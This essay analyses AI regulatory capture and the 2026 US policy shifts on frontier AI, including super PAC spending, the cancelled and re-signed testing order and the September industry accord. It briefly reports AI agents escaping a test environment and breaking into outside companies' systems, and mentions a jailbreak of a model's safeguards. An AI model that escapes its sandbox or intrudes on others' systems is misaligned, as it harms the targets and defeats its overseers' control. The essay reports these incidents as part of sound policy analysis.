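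Outside money also pays for people who work inside government. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI specialists who worked in congressional offices through a fellowship run by a scientific society. The former staffer Wei and colleagues interviewed thought extra technical staff sometimes made Congress less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That effect could come from the funders' influence or from the staff's technical knowledge.

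Safety advocates use the same channel. Politico found that the Horizon Institute for Public Service paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main backer was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which got much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million to RAND, the research organisation that helped with President Biden's executive order on AI that year. (Wei was a fellow at RAND, which used donations to fund his team's study.) Under Carpenter's test, the grants are evidence that the foundation had a way to influence the order, but not that the order would have been different without the money.

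### Shared outlook

Officials may come to see an issue as the industry does without anyone pressuring them. This is the hardest channel to measure, but Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu measured it among American judges in *Ideas Have Consequences*. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of all federal judges attended a short economics course that corporations and foundations helped fund. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulatory agencies more often.

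Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for a similar effect in six hearings on AI that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She read 15 hours of testimony and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must lead it, with light regulation, to protect American values from China.

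In her best example, Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. He also said there that he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some of the experts he had heard from wanted one.

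The order of events weakens her other examples. An Nvidia executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Leach pairs this with Senator Cory Booker's remark that nobody could put it back. But Booker made his remark at the first hearing, four months earlier. Senator Chris Coons also spoke about AI and the Chinese system at the first hearing, while the industry witness whose warning about China Leach quotes at most length appeared at the fifth. The senators could have picked up these ideas from the industry outside these hearings, or from newspapers and films.

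Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the industry, but she classes only eight of the 21 people on her own list simply as tech industry. Two more were academics with industry ties, and the last hearing consisted of critics such as William Saunders and Helen Toner. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hearings had turned them against regulation. Congress did not pass the proposal.

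### Campaign money

In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment on whether campaign donations help people get access to congressional officials. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the office was told the visitors were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

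AI money entered American elections on a large scale in 2026 through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Most of its money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). By April, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

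Its main opponent is Public First, which supports AI safety rules and is tied to a non-profit that received $20 million from Anthropic. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said the non-profit opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that two Democratic strategists started a third group, Guardrails Alliance, in June with support from union members and AI safety researchers.

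Safety groups opposed to light regulation initially outspent the other side, by nearly $28 million to $22 million as of late June, according to Fortune (2026). Sledge (2026) later traced the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary for Congress and said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

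Both networks had impressive records, but a group can get such a record by choosing candidates who would win anyway. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in primaries, 25 had won and one had lost, CNBC reported, and every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won. Both networks even supported the same candidate for governor of Florida, Republican Byron Donalds. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

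White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI groups' largest general election spending went to the losing side in that state, and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was a rival group with an interest in pleasing its own donors.

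Election results may understate the money's influence. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would oppose candidates who aimed to "kill America's advanced technological future". One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials took this as a threat against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Election results would not show that a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of becoming the next Bores. Evidence of this effect is very hard to find because it would have to come from bills that nobody introduced.

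### When access changes the outsiders

Access can also change critics. The academics who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) wanted a broad discussion of military robots, but by 2013 the committee belonged to a campaign with a single demand, and its members were addressing diplomats in Geneva. Scholars who studied the committee use the term "gentrification" for its change from a loose academic collective into a more conventional campaign group.

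Gentrification is a milder charge than capture. ICRAC did not adopt the view of the armies it criticised, and the diplomats took up its concerns. But the negotiations also influenced the critics, probably by narrowing the range of issues they raised. The campaign left out ICRAC's early ideas about nuclear-armed drones and robot weapons in space, since a group that wants to take part in a negotiation has to discuss what is on the agenda.

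Employment is a stronger pull than diplomacy. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of people at a conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large share had. They may have learned there what they later criticised. Many people who fear AI have also taken jobs at the companies that build it, believing they can make it safer from inside, and their shares gain value if the company succeeds.

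An outside critic who takes an inside job hasn't necessarily changed their mind. Fred Iklé, who attacked launch-under-attack in the press, joined the Reagan administration, and planners expanded the option while he was there. He may have argued against it and lost. Showing capture would require finding that an outsider's position changed after they gained access, while the evidence stayed the same.

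### The charge against safety advocates

People who distrust the AI safety movement accuse it of serving the leading companies, but they disagree about how. Some follow Stigler and say fear of catastrophe will produce licences and other burdens that only the largest companies can bear. Others say safety talk will let companies escape binding law. The two groups can hardly both be right about the same rule, since one expects too much regulation and the other too little.

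Yew and Judge develop the second argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). Companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level. They present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on when defending these voluntary promises, but describe the science of testing as too young when legislators propose binding rules. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's reply to SB 1047, in which the company called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable and gives legislators another reason to wait. On this view, promises such as the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 can take the place of law.

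Yew and Judge see a similar problem in how companies describe other safety work. They argue that using one AI system to train another to behave well can hide the human workers involved and blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, adds that the safety label can make harmful systems look safe. Separately, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final act exempts much of it.

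But Yew and Judge criticise companies, not independent advocates, and they do not claim that the safety techniques fail. Both worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley safety research centre that Stuart Russell founded. Other safety researchers, including Stephen Casper, have also criticised the demand for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. The advocates' record on legislation also suggests that the safety movement does not work for the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, which included audits and penalties, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

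The charge is harder to dismiss for groups that received money from one company. The former staffer also argued that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors must pay for it too. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan, and Anthropic was already publishing one when it endorsed the bill. Its $20 million for Public First also supports candidates who defend such laws. Anthropic can reply that the state's expert group recommended similar disclosure, and that a rule can be good for both a company and the public. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that advocates gave up a better rule because Anthropic preferred the weaker one.

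### The charge against the companies

The opposite charge is that AI companies capture policy by keeping rules weak. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a rapid campaign to present regulation as needless bureaucracy that holds back innovation. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that weak regulation is as bad as none, and calls for testing before release and firm bans on the worst uses of AI. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues count 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture, and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

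Many of the individual facts are solid. Companies did ask for the exemptions and delays they later got, and Wei and colleagues note that many who support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But a count of mechanisms shows only how often companies tried to influence policy, or how often observers thought they were trying. It doesn't show how much policy changed as a result, which is the part of Carpenter's test that most accusations fail. Many programmers and academics, for example, had also asked for the open-source exemption that Google wanted.

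Defenders of the companies can also point out that the companies often lose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for setting limits on its product, which a captured department would be unlikely to do. Officials who chose light rules often had their own reasons, such as competition with China or Newsom's early fear of overregulating. These examples show that the industry does not control the government, but they are less persuasive about the details of a bill, where few voters are watching and a company needs to change only a clause.

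Officials depend on AI companies for expertise, and some writers use the resulting danger of capture as an argument for regulating less. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to control AI will rely on the dominant companies' expertise and so may write laws that suit them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes capture part of its case against a central government regulator. But without a regulator, the companies make the decisions themselves.

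Wei and colleagues recommend reducing the dependence on industry instead. They want government and civil society to employ more of their own technical experts, researchers to have independent funding, and policymakers to consult groups outside the industry before anyone drafts a bill. Most of their interviewees doubted that making lobbyists disclose their meetings would be enough.

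## How the White House changed course on frontier AI in 2026

President Trump cancelled an order on AI testing in May 2026 after phone calls from three technology leaders, and twelve days later he signed almost the same text. Reporters dated that year's White House decisions to the day and sometimes the hour, which makes it possible to compare four explanations for the change of course: what the newest models could do, company heads' access to the president, public opinion before the midterm elections, and rivalry with China. The dates are more reliable than the reported motives, because many details come from anonymous officials who had taken sides in an internal argument.

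### The hands-off policy of 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had told companies to give the government the results of their safety tests on powerful models. Three days later he signed a replacement that promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

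David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, collects these statements. The administration's main strategy paper, the *2025 AI Action Plan*, gave most of its tasks to government agencies and few to companies.

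The stated reason was that heavy rules would stifle American companies and make the country lose its lead. But the government still steered the industry through trade restrictions, immigration controls and industrial policy. For that reason, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who called the policy "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement".

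### Mythos and the officials who took it up

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but gave about 50 companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before hackers had a similar tool.

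Anthropic's warning was more believable because limiting access to Mythos cost the company sales, although the announcement also advertised the model's abilities. Officials could judge the model for themselves, because the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so the danger was not limited to one company.

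Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to 120, citing security. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so some officials were phasing out the company's models while others were trying to get Mythos for their agencies.

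By early May the administration was discussing an executive order on reviewing new models before release, much like the Biden policy it had scrapped. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models. The White House cyber office was also working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI used by federal, state and local governments, but one of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said that work had begun before Mythos.

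Officials disagreed about how far to go. National security officials feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack, while economic and technology officials feared delays to new products. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also competed to run the tests.

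### The signing that Trump cancelled

These arguments produced a mild draft order. Most of it required the government to defend its own computers. Companies could choose to ask whether a new model was dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and if it was, they could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it. The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to the Oval Office for a signing on Thursday 21 May. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the plan.

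Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him by phone.

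Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still attended briefings. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that three officials briefed him on the draft and that he at first signalled he could accept it. Late on Wednesday night he began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling his own staff, and a senior official later said that he had "derailed" the order. He reportedly feared that voluntary testing would in practice become a licensing requirement and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

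Sacks's worry had some basis, even though the draft explicitly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In August, as the signed order was taking effect, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks and other regulated companies might treat the government's check as a seal of inspection. A developer that skipped the check could then lose customers without breaking any rule.

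In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described other drawbacks of the draft order. Companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not, and CAISI might not have the staff to handle every model. The government would also help choose which "trusted partners" got early access, so it could favour some companies over others. They still thought the order was worth signing. Without it, they argued, the government would keep getting access through private deals with no stable rules, and would probably overreact after the first serious attack. Frazier had earlier proposed a similar review period himself, so he had an interest in this view.

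Musk's and Zuckerberg's objections are harder to explain, because they could have ignored the scheme. Musk's company xAI had agreed to early testing only about two weeks before. Anthropic and OpenAI were already limiting access to their strongest hacking models, so a review period would probably have been less of a burden for them than for competitors with no such programme. But neither man's exact words to Trump are public.

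Semafor reported that the lobbying worked because Musk and others could appeal to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. The council's director had suggested licensing a week earlier, so there was disagreement even within a single office. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. One source gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted".

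### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a leaked copy of the May draft. The main differences are in the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

| Provision | May draft | Objection or demand | Signed order |
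|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days | Some companies wanted 14 days | Up to 30 days |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | It might come anyway | Ruled out |
| Deciding which models are covered | A classified test led by the NSA | The public cannot see the standard | The same |
| Choosing early partners | The government helps choose | It might pick favourites | The same |
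| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | The department wanted to keep its lead in testing | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that institute |

The 30 days end when a model is released to other trusted partners. Several news accounts counted them back from the public release, which usually comes later, so the government could have more time to study a model than those accounts suggest.

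Observers disagreed about who had won. CSIS thought the order proved that opponents of regulation still dominated, because the review period had shrunk and the scheme remained voluntary. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, quoted a former counsel to Vance who concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". That reading is closer to the truth about the May lobbying, since the order kept the features that had worried Sacks. The calls to Trump delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped cut the review period by two-thirds, though companies had already been pressing for a shorter one.

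CSIS is right that the order demanded little. Most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so for them the order mainly added more agencies. Its stated reason was that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations". It is much less clear who persuaded Trump to sign than who had persuaded him not to.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 10 June Dario Amodei called for more than the order required. He wanted qualified third parties to run mandatory tests on models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

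Two days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees, from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to the company, the government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it posed no more risk than models already on sale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the order followed concerns that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised with the White House.

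This went much further than anything in the May draft. After declining to require a test before release, the government had in effect withdrawn a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought Amodei had brought this on himself with "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also blamed Anthropic for inviting controls, but he saw the directive as a serious escalation in political control of computing.

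The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the directive. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that officials may also have wanted to punish the company, but the evidence is mixed. In the spring the administration let OpenAI widen access to GPT-5.5 with less scrutiny than it gave Anthropic's Mythos. But in late June OpenAI also restricted its newest models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Concern about hacking therefore extended beyond Anthropic, although the government gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

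Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the unpredictability of US policy. Foreign cyber defenders lost a tool they needed, and the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. In June, Anthropic also repeated its call for a global pause in AI development, which Chatham House judged unacceptable to the administration. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter made a milder request in late July.

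### OpenAI's disclosure and the stalled regulator

By 20 July the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, compared it to FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Bessent had helped to write the proposal and Wiles was reviewing it, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of the same story. The proposal was reportedly a response to Silicon Valley leaders' complaints about arbitrary decisions on releases, so June's improvisation had created some demand in the industry for settled rules.

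On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. The disclosure was much harder to dismiss than a forecast because the break-ins had already happened. Meta and Anthropic later disclosed incidents of their own, and Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

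The incidents strengthened the argument for a regulator, but they can't have produced the plan, which Bloomberg had already reported, and they did not get it adopted. Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg raised objections, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites a Business Insider report based on one senior White House official. Zuckerberg reportedly did not ask Trump to drop the plan, only to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation.

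The administration circulated a draft order for the new body that month but then stopped work on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The timing suggests that Zuckerberg's objection contributed. This is weaker evidence than the May calls, because Trump had not scheduled a signing and internal divisions that spring could have delayed any such order.

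### The accord of 29 September

Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the idea for what replaced the regulator, at least for a time. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, where Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and discussed AI with him. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch for technology executives. Five people confirmed the story to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta declined to comment.

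Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (Super intelligence is the administration's new name for all AI.) The signatories represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but neither company signed. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

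1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
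4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord's promise of outside audits goes beyond California's SB 53, which requires none. But SB 53 carries fines, while the accord had no penalties and at first no deadlines. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to its text, laws may eventually be needed.

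The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks celebrated the companies' "accepting responsibility". It also describes a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from inside the company months before the break-ins. The accord's second layer, an internal team, is therefore useful only if managers listen to it. The board committee might help if its members hear from the staff directly.

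On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on dates for putting the four layers into practice. The companies will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews also have January dates. The auditors will therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. The commitments are still non-binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety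 Control Deadlines*).

### Weighing the four causes

The demonstrated abilities of AI models best explain why the administration acted at all. Officials who had mocked warnings about AI for more than a year were considering tests before release within a month of the Mythos announcement. Nothing else changed as sharply in those weeks. The accord also supports this explanation, because its clause about models that hack into systems closely matches what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer. But such a demonstration isn't always necessary, since Biden had asked companies for test results in 2023, when no model could do what Mythos did.

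Officials knew about Mythos in May and about the break-ins in August, but this was not enough to produce binding rules, and the plans they were considering shrank or stalled in both months. Company heads' access to officials better explains this. In May the calls came hours before the cancellation, and officials told several news organisations that the calls had caused it. In September a company head drafted the policy himself. Critics who think industry has captured AI policy can cite the accord as evidence, but they would still have to show that the government would otherwise have adopted something stronger.

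Access did not always work against regulation, since Jassy's complaint reportedly led to the toughest measure of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI also had access, but they supported the May order through the normal process, while its opponents reached Trump after that process had finished. Speaking last may have mattered more than official authority, since Sacks no longer held his White House post. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried that policy depended on whoever had talked to Trump most recently.

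Public opinion favoured stronger rules than the administration adopted. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president in an open letter to make testing compulsory. On 22 May, the day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. By September Trump's approval rating had fallen to 32%, and 74% of Americans said they did not trust AI executives, according to polls cited in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026).

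If votes had been the main motive, Trump could have offered compulsory testing before November. He chose voluntary measures in both the June order and the accord, although the wish to be seen doing something may have helped bring them about. After sweeping Democratic victories in the midterms, the White House cancelled a technology panel with Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). A month later the task force was still setting deadlines with the companies for unenforceable commitments. The election may have made Trump warier of appearing beside technology executives, but there is little sign yet that it changed what he asked of them.

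Rivalry with China was the reason Trump gave most clearly, but it had been a factor since 2025, so it can't explain why policy changed in April or why he signed in June what he had refused in May. It better explains why the plans did not require companies to wait for permission. The June directive was an exception, though it too relied on a law for keeping technology from foreigners. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found that directive baffling because the same government had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

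On the morning of 21 May, Sacks and Trump both talked about losing the lead to China. Sacks may have persuaded Trump with this argument, or he may only have had to remind him of it, since Trump's administration had been making it for more than a year.
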